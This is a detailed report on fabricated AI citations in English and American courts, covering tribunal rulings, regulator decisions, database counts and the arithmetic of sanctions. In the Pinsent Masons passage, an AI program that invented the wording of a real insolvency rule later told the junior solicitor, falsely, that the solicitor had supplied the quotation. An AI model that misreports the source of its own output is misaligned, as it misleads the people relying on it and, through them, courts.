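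A wasted costs order can cover only costs that the lawyer's conduct caused. If a judge spots a fabricated case before the opponent has spent anything on it, there may be nothing to repay, however serious the conduct. In that situation, an American judge could still impose a fine.

The sums in Ayinde's case were far smaller than the $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Most of the $110,204 was the other side's fees and costs, the part closest to wasted costs, and the Oregon dispute had involved far more legal work.

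American courts also name lawyers and refer them for discipline, sometimes along with heavy fines, but they treat referral as one option among several. Judge Wang fined the MyPillow lawyers twice and referred neither of them. Under Sharp's approach, the first incident would probably have led to a referral. An English lawyer may therefore leave court owing little or nothing, then wait months or years to learn whether the regulator will end their career.

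## Decisions in England and Wales since Ayinde

The Upper Tribunal's immigration chamber hears appeals from first-level immigration judges and some claims for judicial review. Within three weeks of the Ayinde judgment, two of the chamber's judges handed a copy of it to a barrister, Muhammad Mujeebur Rahman, during a hearing. He had drafted grounds of appeal in March 2025 that relied on a Court of Appeal decision called *Y (China)* [2010] EWCA Civ 116. No such decision exists, and the number belongs to *YH (Iraq)*. Rahman told the judges he was not relying on *YH (Iraq)* and offered other authorities, but none of them raised the issues he had attributed to *Y (China)*.

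The judges asked him to reconsider over lunch with the Ayinde judgment in front of him. EIN's *Immigration tribunal warns on AI misuse* recounts that he returned and assured them, on the basis of "ChatGPT research", that *Y (China)* was genuine. When they told him to file a copy, he handed in internet printouts. On 24 June he wrote that he had meant to cite *YH (Iraq)*, and blamed acute illness. In July he accepted that *YH (Iraq)* was not relevant either.

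Rahman used ChatGPT. The judges found that he had attempted to mislead them and had acted without integrity, honesty or competence. They also found that he had not deliberately submitted false material, because he did not know at first that ChatGPT could invent cases. These findings are compatible if he was dishonest in his answers to the tribunal and not in the original citation. The judges referred him to the Bar Standards Board.

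### Two immigration solicitors

In October and November 2025, three judges of the same chamber questioned two solicitors about false citations. They dated their ruling 17 November, but the legal press did not cover it until February 2026, in reports such as the Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations* (2026).

Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT* reports that Tahir Mohammed worked at a Manchester firm. He had cited *Horleston v SSHD* [2007] EWCA Civ 654 in an application for permission to appeal. The judges could find no reported case of that name, and the citation number belongs to an equal pay case. Mohammed first blamed human error and stated "unequivocally" that nobody had used an AI model to draft the grounds. In October he wrote that he had checked his browsing history, found no explanation, and could no longer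 rule out AI. At the hearing, his best guess was that he had clicked on "AI Mode" in a Google search without realising it.

The panel itself asked Google about *Horleston*. Google's AI suggested that the case concerned fairness and asylum applications, and listed the judges who had supposedly decided it. The list changed when the panel reworded the question. Because the panel had given Google the name, the test showed that the AI would elaborate on a fake case, but not that it had supplied this one. AI use is probable here but not proved. Mohammed had already reported himself to the SRA and to the Immigration Advice Authority, which regulates immigration advisers. The panel said it would otherwise have referred him.

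The second solicitor, Zubair Rasheed of City Law Practice, was responsible for the grounds that misdescribed *Dzineku-Liggison*. He said Waheed Malik, a "part-time trainee lawyer", had drafted them from an outdated template, practitioners' blogs and personal notes. Under questioning, he called Malik a "very junior caseworker" and then revealed that Malik was his brother.

Rasheed also said that he had not checked the draft because his mother was ill, but the medical evidence placed her illness in August, two months after he filed the claim. He offered to show the judges a spreadsheet of who had worked on each case, but this case was not on it. He then said that the firm would have deleted the entry in March 2025, three months before the claim began.

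Rasheed, who had not written the draft, accepted that Malik had relied on AI-generated citations. The judges referred Rasheed to the SRA. They thought Malik had probably worked on other files, which nobody could now identify, and that those might also contain false citations.

### Supervision and client documents

The Upper Tribunal used the two cases to give general guidance. Solicitors are responsible for the work they delegate and must warn staff about the dangers of using non-specialist AI for research and drafting. A supervisor who misses a junior's false citations is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own, because the supervisor also fails to help the junior learn. When Rasheed said that his staff had no means of using AI, the judges replied that anyone with access to Google has access to AI, so banning chatbots is not enough to deal with the risk.

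In Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University* (2025), Judge Charman, sitting in the county court, made a wasted costs order against the firm Gordon & Thompson, which had cited nonexistent cases to support amending a client's claim. One citation led to a case about compulsory purchase and another to an immigration appeal. He did not separately refer the firm's solicitor, Newton. He found that administrative staff had put the false material before the court, and he understood that the SRA would hear of the costs order anyway, according to Legal Futures' *Judge blames law firm not solicitor for fake AI cases*. On the Upper Tribunal's reasoning, the next question would be who should have been supervising those staff.

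Mohammed also admitted pasting draft emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve them and uploading Home Office decision letters for it to summarise. The judges said that putting confidential documents into an "open-source" tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, breaches client confidentiality and waives legal privilege, the client's right to keep legal advice secret. They said this might itself justify a referral to the regulator and should in any event be reported to the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. They considered closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot safe for tasks like summarising.

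The warning is sensible, but its reasoning is imprecise. ChatGPT is not open-source in the usual sense, and text typed into it goes to OpenAI's servers rather than to a public website. The risk is that OpenAI will keep the text or train models on it, which depends on the account type and settings. Privilege also belongs to the client, so it is debatable whether a solicitor can waive it by accident. Neither case's outcome depended on these points, and a court that hears full argument on them might disagree.

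### Contempt and litigants without lawyers

Before a hearing in March 2026, an opposing barrister challenged the authorities cited in a skeleton argument (a written outline of a party's case) from the firm AML Legal. The firm had another barrister prepare a replacement, which acknowledged that the original contained inaccurate citations. Solicitor News reported that the lawyer responsible admitted failing to verify a paralegal's research and said AI tools may have been used.

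Judge Grimshaw declined to start contempt proceedings. He thought the evidence did not establish that the solicitors knew the material was false, rather than having been negligent or reckless. Under the Ayinde test, recklessness is a harder question than negligence, because a lawyer who does not care whether a case exists arguably has no honest belief that it does.

Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Transcript of judgment re contempt M00DD215* (2026) describes appeal papers that cited a case called *C v C* with a number apparently belonging to a ruling about disclosure in family proceedings. The papers also contained the sentence "Your case contained disputed facts about re-entry", which seemed out of place. It reads like part of a chatbot's reply pasted in by mistake, but that is only an inference.

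Judges have shown more sympathy to people without lawyers. In *D (a child)*, the Court of Appeal cleared a mother who had used AI of intending to mislead. The Law Society of Ireland's *London court absolves mother after AI use* (2025) reports the judge's remark that litigants in person are "in a difficult position putting forward legal arguments". That sympathy may not extend to a lawyer who helps such a person behind the scenes. In *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath*, the High Court described one bogus authority as "falsely created by AI". The law firm CMS, in *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd*, reads the ruling as a warning that any lawyer connected with such material risks referral or contempt proceedings, even if they are unnamed or unpaid.

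### Pinsent Masons

Large firms make these mistakes as well as small immigration practices. Pinsent Masons, an international firm, made one in a routine application to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases because he was changing firms. No opponent checks such applications. The judge, Mark Mullen, asked what power he had to release a departing liquidator from liability. The firm replied on 30 March 2026 that rule 12.37(5) of the Insolvency Rules gave him an express power, and quoted the supposed text in italics. The High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026) explains that the real rule 12.37(5) is about who may apply. Mullen could not find the quoted words anywhere in the rules.

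He suspected a hallucination, and the firm confirmed it by producing 59 pages of exchanges between a junior solicitor, referred to in the judgment as Lawyer A, and an AI program the firm was piloting. On 20 March the program had attributed the nonexistent power to rule 12.37(5). When Lawyer A asked for the exact wording, the program supplied the invented text with a warning to verify it on the government's legislation website, which Lawyer A apparently did not do.

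Ten days later, Lawyer A asked again and received the same text and a similar warning, then asked where the quotation had come from. The program replied, incorrectly, that Lawyer A had supplied it. Lawyer A said it was more of a paraphrase, and the program recommended checking the rule and quoting it exactly. Nine minutes later, Lawyer A sent the letter. The text no longer had quotation marks around it, but it was still in italics and introduced by the words "provides as follows".

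Two solicitors senior to Lawyer A had approved the letter without looking up the rule. The partner, Steven Cottee, replied that the documents looked "good to go". Samantha Poulton, a senior associate, gave the letter only a cursory review because Cottee had already checked it. Neither knew that Lawyer A had used AI.

When Mullen pointed out that the words did not exist, Lawyer A pasted the whole of rule 12.37 into the program, which produced a draft acknowledging the error and withdrawing the claim. Lawyer A objected to an apology in the next version and asked for an explanation of why the first letter had mentioned the rule. Poulton, who assumed that Lawyer A had drawn on several provisions, wanted the letter to explain that the text was a summary. The firm told the court that the text was a "summary conclusion" and "not intended as a direct quotation". Mullen could not accept this explanation.

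Mullen considered whether Lawyer A might be in contempt. The later exchanges could look like an attempt to create a cover story, but they could also show a serious lack of care, and Lawyer A had told the program that "we dont want to mislead". He decided that pursuing contempt would be disproportionate and left the question of honesty to the SRA. The firm had already reported itself, and Lawyer A wrote to the regulator after the hearing. Mullen named Cottee and Poulton but not Lawyer A, the solicitor most responsible for the error, who had not yet had a chance to respond.

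Pinsent Masons had warned staff about hallucinations in its AI policy and told them to check all output, but Mullen still publicly admonished the firm for misleading the court twice. He added that if the firm had given the true reason and apologised when he first challenged the quotation, he might have done no more than ensure that it covered its clients' costs.

### Two incidents at the Crown Prosecution Service

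The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales and also represents foreign authorities in extradition cases. Its first incident involving fabricated citations arose in two people's appeals against extradition to Romania. The Law Gazette reported that the CPS, in grounds of opposition prepared in 2025, cited two nonexistent authorities to argue that the reasoning in *Pilecki v Poland*, a 2008 House of Lords decision, still applied. A junior barrister repeated both citations in a later document. Nobody noticed that they were fake when the court considered permission to appeal, although they were in its papers.

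Junior counsel later raised questions inside the prosecution team, shortly before the other side did. The prosecution's skeleton argument in February 2026 omitted the two authorities without telling the court why. According to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, the CPS said that AI "may have been" the immediate source and that the operative cause was a human failure to verify. Legal Futures reported this as an admission that AI had produced the cases, but in the words quoted, the CPS acknowledged only that this was possible.

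Senior managers reviewed 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer and found no similar problems. In the High Court's judgment of 8 July, *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (2026), Mr Justice Sweeting accepted the CPS's apology and rejected both appeals. Legal Futures saw no indication that he had applied the Ayinde guidance on whether to take further action. This is hard to reconcile with Sharp's view of when a referral is appropriate. The barrister Matthew Lee, quoted by Legal Futures, pointed out that readers may assume someone has checked a citation because it has appeared more than once. This may have happened with Leslie's draft order in Georgia.

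The second incident began with a prosecutor's record of a decision, not a written argument to a court. A boy, acting through his mother, challenged the CPS's decision to continue prosecuting him for a serious offence he allegedly committed at age 11. The senior prosecutor who recorded that decision cited a non-existent 2024 case, *R v J*, three times. On 15 October 2026 she said she had meant *R v JTB*, a 2009 House of Lords decision. The boy's lawyers argued that the principles she relied on were not in that case (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*).

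The High Court found the position "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference. The judges said the question was whether the principles in the record were wrong in law, and they had already rejected the boy's criticisms of those principles. The Georgia Supreme Court had been stricter in *Payne*, where it vacated the order without deciding whether the result was correct. The English approach avoids repeating a decision that would probably come out the same way, but it also gives public bodies less reason to check their citations, as long as they get the law right.

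The judges did not explain how *R v J* entered the record. EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026) cites a Guardian report that an AI-generated search summary may have supplied it. AI use is only suspected in this incident too.

### Other disputes reported in November 2026

The Guardian described further cases on 26 November, and Bot Mutiny summarised its account. In a High Court dispute between tax lawyers, the judge called the use of "generative AI hallucinations" "unacceptable". In another, between two Nigerian oil companies over $21 million, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. The judge warned about relying on "the product of AI without verification". Both judges evidently regarded AI as the source of the errors, which is stronger evidence than a suspicion in the press,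 although they may have inferred it without an admission.

The Guardian's list also included the Pinsent Masons case, in which an AI program had invented the wording of a real rule. Bot Mutiny's summary incorrectly refers to a "fictitious statute".

In one criminal case on the list, which involved no false citation, a police officer had uploaded a transcript of interviews with a mother to Copilot and asked it for a victim's statement that would "make a judge or reader weep". The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. The Upper Tribunal named Copilot as a safe choice for summarising, but closed tools like it protect only the confidentiality of what users enter.

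Some judges now worry that their own rulings will spread fake cases. One judge, quoted in Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), left out the names of suspected hallucinated cases because the decision would be published online, where a language model might collect them and cite them again.

### What the regulators have decided

The first disciplinary tribunal decision on a lawyer's use of AI arose from the lawyer's own AI-assisted defence, not from a judge's referral. Abhishek Kumar, the foreign lawyer whom the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal struck off, was already facing proceedings over a criminal conviction for knowingly employing a client who had no right to work in Britain. SRA's *Abhishek Kumar* (2026) dates the decision to prosecute him to 7 November 2025, four months before he filed the defence that led to a second set of allegations.

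The SRA's barrister found errors in that defence on 8 April 2026, and the SRA drew Kumar's attention to the Ayinde judgment. He replied the next day with what he presented as corrections. He had used AI for that email too, and it contained new errors, including the word "prosecutor" quoted from a judgment that does not contain it. He admitted this on 13 April.

The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026) refers in its summary to nonexistent cases, but the four authorities it discusses from Kumar's defence are all real. He gave the wrong citations for two and relied on the other two for points they do not support. The tribunal did not consider typing errors in citations serious enough to be misconduct.

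Kumar said he was ill, could not afford a lawyer, and had thought Ayinde applied only to solicitors. The SRA did not allege dishonesty. The tribunal nevertheless rated his culpability as very high, mainly because he had repeated the conduct after a warning. It said it would have struck him off for the AI allegation alone. That penalty is far harsher than the short licence suspensions in Colorado and California. But the tribunal said each case would depend on its facts and that it did not want to constrain later panels. A solicitor who makes one mistake and admits it promptly has good grounds to expect a lighter penalty.

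The tribunal gave judgment on the AI allegations on 25 August, less than six months after the defence was filed. They moved quickly because proceedings were already under way, the false material was in the tribunal's own files, and Kumar admitted using AI. The older allegation took much longer. Kumar was convicted in January 2024, the SRA decided to prosecute more than 21 months later, and the tribunal gave judgment after another nine months. The SRA may not have learned of the conviction immediately.

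The outcomes of ordinary referrals are harder to trace. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) breaks down 100 confirmed, suspected and disputed incidents by court and tribunal. It lists one from the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal and none from the tribunal that disciplines barristers. Lee published it in late October 2026, nearly 17 months after the High Court referred Forey, Amadigwe and Hussain. However, regulators can close a complaint or impose a lesser penalty without a tribunal hearing, so a collection made up mainly of court and tribunal decisions could easily miss referrals resolved that way.

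## How many cases there are and who files them

Lee's tracker covers only the United Kingdom. Most figures on the wider problem come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database that Damien Charlotin started in April 2025. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), Charlotin was discussing the limits of language models in law when he realised how little data existed on hallucinations, and he wanted to know whether they "were actually an issue". He had already built a database of nearly 200,000 legal citations for his doctorate at Cambridge.

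### What counts as an entry

Charlotin includes a decision if the court or tribunal discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated content. An opponent's accusation is not enough. The content is usually a false citation, but in *Concord v. Anthropic* an expert witness had cited a real article with the wrong title and authors.

A decision qualifies for the database whatever its outcome, so the entries include warnings and orders to show cause as well as fines. This suits Charlotin's original question, because a judge who only issues a warning has still found a fabricated case. But the total is not a count of sanctions, and Vaquill specifically warns against treating it as one.

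Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and calls this a judgement call. A stricter rule would exclude many cases, because people often deny using AI or cannot say which tool they used. In 321 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, the database lists the tool as "Implied", and in another 145 as "Unidentified". But a few of the errors may be human, and it can be hard to tell. When Judge Wang imposed her second fine in the MyPillow case, she suspected AI but did not find that it was responsible.

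One entry can cover a single false citation or dozens, and one lawyer can account for several entries. The database also contains some mistakes. When Pfefferkorn checked 117 American entries labelled as involving lawyers or their staff, she found that two involved self-represented litigants and one was a duplicate.

Charlotin finds decisions through tips from readers, targeted searches and automated extraction. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get, so the American share of the total (about 68% in October 2026) partly reflects access to records.

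The database cannot include false citations that nobody noticed, or those that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about them. Decisions that never reach the internet are also likely to be missing. UNC Law Library compared Charlotin's American entries in early June 2026 with the decisions that carry a hallucination warning on Lexis and Westlaw:

| Collection | Federal | State | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
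| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The three federal counts are within about 10% of one another, which suggests that Charlotin finds most of the federal decisions that mention the problem. The state counts differ far more, and Westlaw has fewer than half as many as Charlotin. All three collections probably miss the most decisions in state courts.

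### Growth and the fall in 2026

The database held 719 cases in January, when Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) discussed it. It held about 1,200 in early April, 1,455 on 17 May and 2,184 on 10 October. Of the October cases, 1,492 were American. By 23 November it held 2,334, according to Robert.

These totals show how fast Charlotin adds decisions, not how often people file false citations. Robert's quarterly figures for 2026, by contrast, fall from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

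Some of this fall will probably disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves about 940 cases from before 2026. The database had only 719 cases in January, so he seems to have added more than 200 older decisions since then. If he finds late-2026 decisions at a similar rate, the third quarter could end up close to the first. The drop from about four cases a day in the third quarter to two in the fourth is harder to explain this way, but the fourth-quarter decisions have also had the least time to reach him. Decisions also lag behind filings, as when Wang fined the MyPillow lawyers in July 2025 for a brief from February.

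Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. However, the newest free version of ChatGPT that Liu and colleagues tested made more false citations than the one from mid-2024. Charlotin could still be right if lawyers have moved to better, paid products while self-represented litigants still use free ones. In that case, self-represented litigants should make up a growing share of the entries, but their share of the American entries has risen only slightly, from 59% for 2025 to 61% for the first seven months of 2026.

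Charlotin does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered", even though he sells an automated citation checker and would have a commercial reason to say the opposite. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the law-firm software company Clio, gives a rough rate of one documented hallucination per 41,000 American cases. Clio divided the approximately 40 million cases filed since January 2023 by the 955 or so that the database then listed.

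That is a minimum, because it includes only the hallucinations a court noticed and wrote about. The 40 million also include many cases in which nobody files a legal argument, such as debt claims that the borrower never answers. The rate among briefs that cite case law must be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

### Lawyers and self-represented litigants in the United States

Vaquill downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 American entries. Of these, 885 involve self-represented litigants and 587 involve lawyers, with one entry in both groups. The remaining 20 or so involve experts, judges and others. The lawyer entries include 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025, 361 from 2026 up to the download, and one with no date. When Elrod cited the database in *Fletcher v. Experian* in February 2026, she put the number of American cases involving lawyers at 239.

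Vaquill is a commercial vendor, so its numbers need a second source. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, made a separate count for the Maryland State Bar Association in late July. She found 208 lawyer entries for 2025, one more than Vaquill, and 256 for 2026 by then, which is consistent with 361 by October. UNC Law Library's figures for June also show about 60% self-represented litigants and 40% lawyers.

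The proportions of cases involving self-represented litigants and lawyers have hardly changed in a year. Pfefferkorn's October 2025 download contained 160 American cases involving self-represented litigants and the 117 involving lawyers and their staff. Both groups have since grown about fivefold. This casts some doubt on the idea that sanctions restrain lawyers. If they did, lawyers' cases should have grown more slowly, since self-represented litigants have no licence to lose and much less to fear from a court.

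Most lawyers in the database have no recorded financial penalty. Vaquill found a sum of more than $1 in 158 of the 587 lawyer entries, or 27%. The median was $3,000, and 69 of the sums were $5,000 or more. The median is not a typical fine or what a lawyer who is caught typically pays, because the sums include awards of the other side's legal fees and exclude lawyers with no recorded sum. The database marks 116 of the lawyer entries, about a fifth, as having led to a professional sanction.

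For 2025, Langham counted 524 American entries of all kinds, with 97 financial sanctions and 59 disciplinary referrals. For 2026 up to 27 July, she counted 668 entries, with 58 financial sanctions and 21 referrals. The share of entries with a financial sanction fell from 19% to 9%, and the share with a referral from 11% to 3%, although she describes a continuing crackdown. Some of the 2026 entries are probably orders to show cause that had not yet led to a penalty, so the gap may narrow. The number of large penalties is rising, but that does not mean a lawyer caught in 2026 was more likely to be punished than one caught in 2025.

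The lawyers' cases are mostly ordinary disputes. Contract claims are the most common (135 entries), followed by personal injury and similar claims (76), civil rights (68) and employment (61).

### Pfefferkorn's study of 114 cases

The database does not record the size of a lawyer's firm, so Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, added it for the cases she downloaded in October 2025. Her download covered orders from June 2023 to early October 2025, and 114 cases remained after she removed the three faulty entries. She read each order to find out which side had filed the false material and who its lawyers were, and searched the court's records if the order did not say. She then looked up each firm's size, mostly on its website. She sometimes had to guess that a lawyer practised alone, for example if the firm was called "Law Office of" somebody and had no website.

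The 114 cases involved 129 firms and government offices, because some cases had more than one firm. Lawyers practising alone made up 65 of the 129 and firms of two to 25 lawyers another 51, together 90% of the total. Only 11 firms were larger, and the remaining two of the 129 were government offices. Two of the larger firms, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, had more than 1,000 lawyers.

Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 64 cases (56%) and defendants' lawyers in 35 (31%). The other 15, which included bankruptcies and family disputes, fit neither label. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including Christopher Kachouroff and William Panichi, a family lawyer who was responsible for four cases within 30 days.

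ChatGPT was the most common tool in the cases where the tool is known, and it is also the most common in Vaquill's larger and newer count. Of the 117 lawyer entries that name a tool, about 57 mention ChatGPT or one of its models, 14 mention Claude, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers.

Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical case involves a small practice using ChatGPT on behalf of a plaintiff. This describes the cases well, but it does not show that small firms make more of these errors relative to their workload. Small firms handle a great deal of American litigation, and the study has no figure for their share of all court filings. Firm size may also partly explain why the typical case involves a plaintiff, because individuals who sue companies tend to hire smaller firms than the companies do.

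Even so, 90% is high, and Pfefferkorn's explanation is plausible. Lawyers in small practices have fewer colleagues to check their work and less support when they are ill or busy. A large firm can also assign someone to find and correct an error before a judge writes about it, which would keep the case out of the database.

### Two counts in Britain

In February 2025, Lee knew of only two or three British cases. His collection reached 76 by early September 2026 and 100 by 28 October. He had expected the technology to improve enough by then to make the problem minor, but writes that he was "proved wrong".

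Most of the 100 entries on his list come from tribunals. Employment tribunals, which hear disputes between workers and employers, account for 24. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions on matters such as tax and immigration, accounts for 21, and the Upper Tribunal for 16. The High Court accounts for 17. The remaining 22 include seven from the Intellectual Property Office and five from the county court. Many people appear before tribunals without a lawyer, especially in employment cases, where the loser does not usually have to pay the winner's legal costs.

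Lee provisionally attributes 64 of the entries to litigants in person and 18 to lawyers or their firms, and classes another 18 as mixed or unclear. He counts companies without a lawyer and lawyers representing themselves as litigants in person.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count, which Bot Mutiny relayed, is much lower, at 25 or more cases. It covers only England and Wales in 2026, while Lee's covers the whole United Kingdom, including several Scottish courts and tribunals, and goes back further. Lee also includes cases where AI use is only possible. The Bureau may also have looked mainly at courts, while most of Lee's entries come from tribunals.

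Unlike Lee's count, the Bureau's includes problems other than false citations, such as the victim's statement that a police officer wrote with Copilot. So only some of its 25 cases are among Lee's 100, and adding the two figures would count those cases twice. Neither figure is an estimate of how many false citations British courts receive.

### How courts treat people without lawyers

Rule 11 also covers self-represented litigants. Judges may fine them for bad legal arguments but usually start with a warning. They also have no law licence for a regulator to revoke.

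Charlotin's database lists eight American decisions from 12 to 23 May 2025 about self-represented litigants. Six ended with a warning or a reminder of the rules. In one of these, *Luther v. Oklahoma DHS*, the judge said using AI was allowed but citing more nonexistent cases could lead to sanctions, including dismissal. In a seventh case, the judge struck a motion and let the plaintiff file it again.

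The eighth, *Newbern v. Desoto County School District*, ended much worse for the plaintiff. She had to show that the police officer she was suing had violated clearly established law, and she cited fabricated cases on that point. The judge dismissed her federal claims against the officer, partly as a sanction, but let possible state-law claims continue because the case involved a child. It is hard to say how much the sanction hurt her, since without real authorities she might have lost the federal claims anyway.

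Judges lose patience when a litigant will not admit the error. Thomson Reuters describes a case in which the court offered a defendant a chance to correct her filing because she had no lawyer. She insisted that the court had "wrongly assumed" that AI had produced her citations. The court replied that AI was the only plausible explanation for so many fake citations, and rejected her motion.

British judges have also become warier. One of the decisions that Lee added in October 2026 calls for "extreme caution" when a litigant in person appears to cite earlier cases. AI can also give judges much more to read. Brett Dixon, president of the Law Society, told the Guardian in November that a lawyer's three pages can become "a rambling 60 pages from a commercial AI". Litigants who cannot afford a lawyer may see AI as the only help available, and Pfefferkorn calls it a scandal that AI has let so many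 of them down.

English courts can be severe with people who know better or who persist. Bandla, the former solicitor who refused to withdraw his fake cases, had to pay £24,727 in costs. Craig Wright, a computer scientist who had falsely claimed to have invented Bitcoin, used AI to produce long documents full of false references after he began representing himself. In May 2025 the High Court ordered him to pay £100,000 in costs and made a three-year civil restraint order barring him from bringing new claims without a judge's permission. The court made the order because of his litigation as a whole, including the false references.

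## Why sanctions have not stopped false citations

American courts punish false citations more heavily than they did in 2023, but the number they find keeps rising. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 361 US decisions involving lawyers in 2026 up to 10 October, compared with 207 in all of 2025. In January 2026, scholars at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, predicted that a lawyer somewhere would cite erroneous AI output that year and that they would have to repeat their warnings. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) reports that they were right. Hoeflich (2026), in *AI & Sanctions*, calls the number of lawyers who still file unchecked AI citations one of the "most puzzling effects" of generative AI on legal practice.

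Sanctions have not deterred enough lawyers to stop the number of known cases from rising. The rise does not show that sanctions have no effect, because fines may have persuaded many lawyers to check their citations while even more lawyers started using AI without checking theirs.

### Rodriguez's case against small fines

Rodriguez, who teaches legal writing at Brooklyn Law School, argues that the present sanctions are failing. He starts from a standard theory of deterrence, in which a rational person weighs the gains from breaking a rule against the likely punishment, and punishment deters when it is certain, severe and swift. He thinks American penalties for false citations are not certain, severe or swift enough, and he proposes amending Rule 11 to fix this.

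In the federal Rule 11 cases he collected, fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500. AI can save a lawyer hours on a brief, so a small fine that most users will never pay may look like a tolerable business cost. Orders to pay the other side's legal fees were much larger, up to $85,567.75, but he found few of them, partly because Rule 11 ordinarily allows them only when a party asks for sanctions.

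The penalty also depends on the judge. Some judges fine lawyers for conduct that others only warn about, and the Second Circuit's bad-faith rule can protect a lawyer who was merely careless. In January 2026, for example, a Pennsylvania federal judge ordered one lawyer to pay $4,000 to a legal services charity over at least eight fabricated citations, while a second lawyer involved only had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). In May, a Maine judge ordered a lawyer to take a course and write new procedures for her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). In June, the Ninth Circuit suspended the two lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* for six months.

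Rodriguez also quotes judges who think fines have failed. In May 2025, an Indiana federal court sanctioned a lawyer who had cited nonexistent cases in three briefs and said that earlier penalties on other lawyers "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent". That November, a court in Washington state wrote that lawyers "have not been sufficiently deterred by financial sanctions imposed to date".

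Judges, however, cannot easily see deterrence working. They meet the lawyers who filed false citations, but cannot identify those who checked their work because they had read about someone else's fine. Rodriguez's list of 50 federal cases also overstates how often judges punish false citations. They imposed Rule 11 sanctions in more than forty of those cases, but he left out cases that ended with a warning. His list also stops in 2025, before the Sixth Circuit's $15,000 fines and the Ninth Circuit's suspensions, so it cannot show whether heavier penalties work better.

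*After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) found a clearer pattern in 100 recent American cases from Charlotin's database. Nearly every highly material error led to a serious consequence. Serious consequences were also much more common when lawyers misled the court, blamed other people or repeated the misconduct, and less common when they admitted the error promptly. Lighter penalties for prompt admission encourage lawyers to confess, which courts need, but they also weaken deterrence during drafting, because a lawyer can plan to apologise if anyone notices the error.

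### When checking pays

A simple version of the theory shows how large a fine would have to be. A lawyer who cares only about money will check a brief if

cost of checking < chance of a false citation × chance of being caught and punished × penalty

Suppose, for illustration, that checking a brief takes $600 worth of a lawyer's time, that an unchecked brief has a 10% chance of containing a false citation, and that courts catch and punish half of the lawyers who file one. Suppose also that the fine is $3,000, the median recorded against lawyers in Charlotin's database. The expected fine for an unchecked brief is then 10% × 50% × $3,000, or $150. Skipping the check saves the lawyer $600, so checking would cost less than skipping it only if the fine exceeded $12,000.

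ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) suggests a different test, in which a firm applies Oregon's fee to each citation and quotation in an AI-drafted brief as if all of them were fabricated, then compares the total with the cost of checking. For 15 citations at $500 each, the total is $7,500, far more than the $600 cost of a check. But this comparison leaves out both of the probabilities assumed above. Including them lowers the expected fine to at most 5% of $7,500, or $375, so skipping the check is still cheaper.

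The result depends heavily on how reliable the AI tool is. At the 6.57% error rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, a brief with 15 citations would have about a 64% chance of containing at least one false citation, if each carried that risk independently. The table compares that figure with the 10% in the example and with a much better tool, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Chance of a false citation in the brief | Expected fine | Penalty at which checking pays |
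|---|---|---|
| 64% | about $960 | about $1,900 |
| 10% | $150 | $12,000 |
| 1% | $15 | $120,000 |

A $3,000 fine is already enough to make checking worthwhile for a brief taken straight from ChatGPT, but the penalty would have to exceed even the $110,204 total in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* to do the same for the much better tool. Better tools should reduce false citations, though they also make the remaining ones harder to deter with fines.

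Most of the $600 cost of a full check goes on reading the cases to confirm what they say. Looking up whether 15 cases exist takes 15 minutes at a minute each, or $75 at $300 an hour. In the 10% example, the lookup pays for itself if it removes at least half of the risk. A $3,000 fine therefore gives a calculating lawyer a reason to look up the cases but a much weaker reason to read them.

Lawyers can also lose much more than the fine. Judges name them in public rulings, clients may leave, and answering an order to show cause takes unpaid time. If these losses came to $30,000, another assumed figure, the total with a $3,000 fine would be $33,000 and its expected value $1,650, well above the cost of checking. Checking would cost less than the expected loss as long as the losses beyond the fine exceeded $9,000.

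False citations can damage a lawyer's credibility even without a sanction. *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught* describes how Judge Guido Calabresi of the Second Circuit has his clerks check the citations in every brief before he reads the arguments. Garner, who writes books on legal style, thinks many judges decide how far to trust a lawyer this way. A misquotation may then weaken the whole brief even if the judge never mentions it.

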